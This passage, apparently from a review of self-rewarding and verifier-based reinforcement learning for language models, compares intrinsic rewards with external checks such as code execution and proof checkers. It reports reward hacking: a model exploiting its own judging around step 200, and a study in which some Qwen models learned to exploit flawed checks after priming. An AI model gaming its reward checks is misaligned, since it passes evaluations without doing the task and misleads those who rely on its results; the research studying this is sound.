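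Absolute Zero trained a general model and a coding model, each with 7 billion parameters, only on problems about code, yet their mathematics scores rose by 10.9 and 15.2 points. Averaged over coding and mathematics, Absolute Zero outscored earlier models trained on tens of thousands of problems chosen by people, and gains rose with model size, from 5.7 points with 3 billion parameters to 13.2 with 14 billion.

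The reward for setting problems is intrinsic by the working definition, because it depends on the model's own success rate. Solving them is like reaching a goal that the agent drew from its own memory, in that the agent supplies the goal but its opinion doesn't decide whether it has succeeded. If the solver answers 12 every time and the program's output is a different number, TTRL would reward the answer, but a check that runs the program in Python would not. Running the program doesn't show whether a problem is worth solving, though, or whether the reasoning behind an answer is acceptable. One Llama model trained this way sometimes wrote worrying chains of thought, which Zhao, Wu and colleagues call an "uh-oh moment".

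### Curiosity bonuses for reasoning

A curiosity bonus rewards a model for doing something new, so it works against a reward for confidence. CoVo, a majority-style method, combines the two by rewarding lines of reasoning that lead consistently to the same answer and adding a separate curiosity term. The curiosity term can add variety, but it can't show that the favoured answer is wrong, because CoVo still uses consistency to judge what is good.

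The study of novelty bonuses for mathematics described earlier avoided this difficulty by rewarding novelty only in correct solutions. Its small gain is evidence that curiosity can aid exploration when added to a verifiable reward, but does not show that curiosity can replace that reward.

### Checks from outside the model

Many problems are much harder to solve than to check. In the number game Countdown, a player might have to make 24 from 3, 5 and 9. Finding 3 × 5 + 9 takes some search, but checking it takes one line of arithmetic. A computer can test a proposed integral numerically, and the proof checker Lean can verify in seconds a proof that took years to find. Ordinary text can provide another outside check, because a program can compare a model's prediction of the next passage with what the writer wrote.

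He and colleagues consider external rewards, such as those from a compiler or proof checker, more promising than rewards based on confidence or agreement, because the checker doesn't become less reliable as the model changes. Their own experiment tests a weaker kind of reward. They trained small Qwen models on Countdown and had each model judge its own solutions. They class this reward as external, but it is intrinsic by the working definition because the model provides the verdict.

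Rewarding the model according to its own judgements worked much better than rewarding average log-probability. The accuracy of the rewards dropped at around step 200, as the model began to exploit its own judging, then recovered and stayed above 50 per cent. An instruction-tuned version of the model went from just over 60 per cent to over 80 per cent correct. The untuned model succeeded with only one of the two judging prompts. Countdown is also an unusually favourable case, because judging a solution takes very little skill.

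An outside check can also correct the vote. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how TTRL can make a popular wrong answer more common each round, and how evidence from an external tool can be used to replace it with a different answer. Checks are harder to find for photographs. In *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models*, a model describes an image as a list of claims, such as the colour of a mug, and a visual checker tests each one. A program then writes questions and computes their answers from the description. The answers follow from the description, but they are right about the photograph only if the checker judged the claims correctly.

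A fixed check can also become easier to cheat as models improve. According to *Checking the Checkers*, whether a model exploits an error in a check depends on whether it can already produce an answer that triggers the error. Llama 3.1 8B resisted cheating even after researchers primed it to cheat, while Qwen models of similar size did not.
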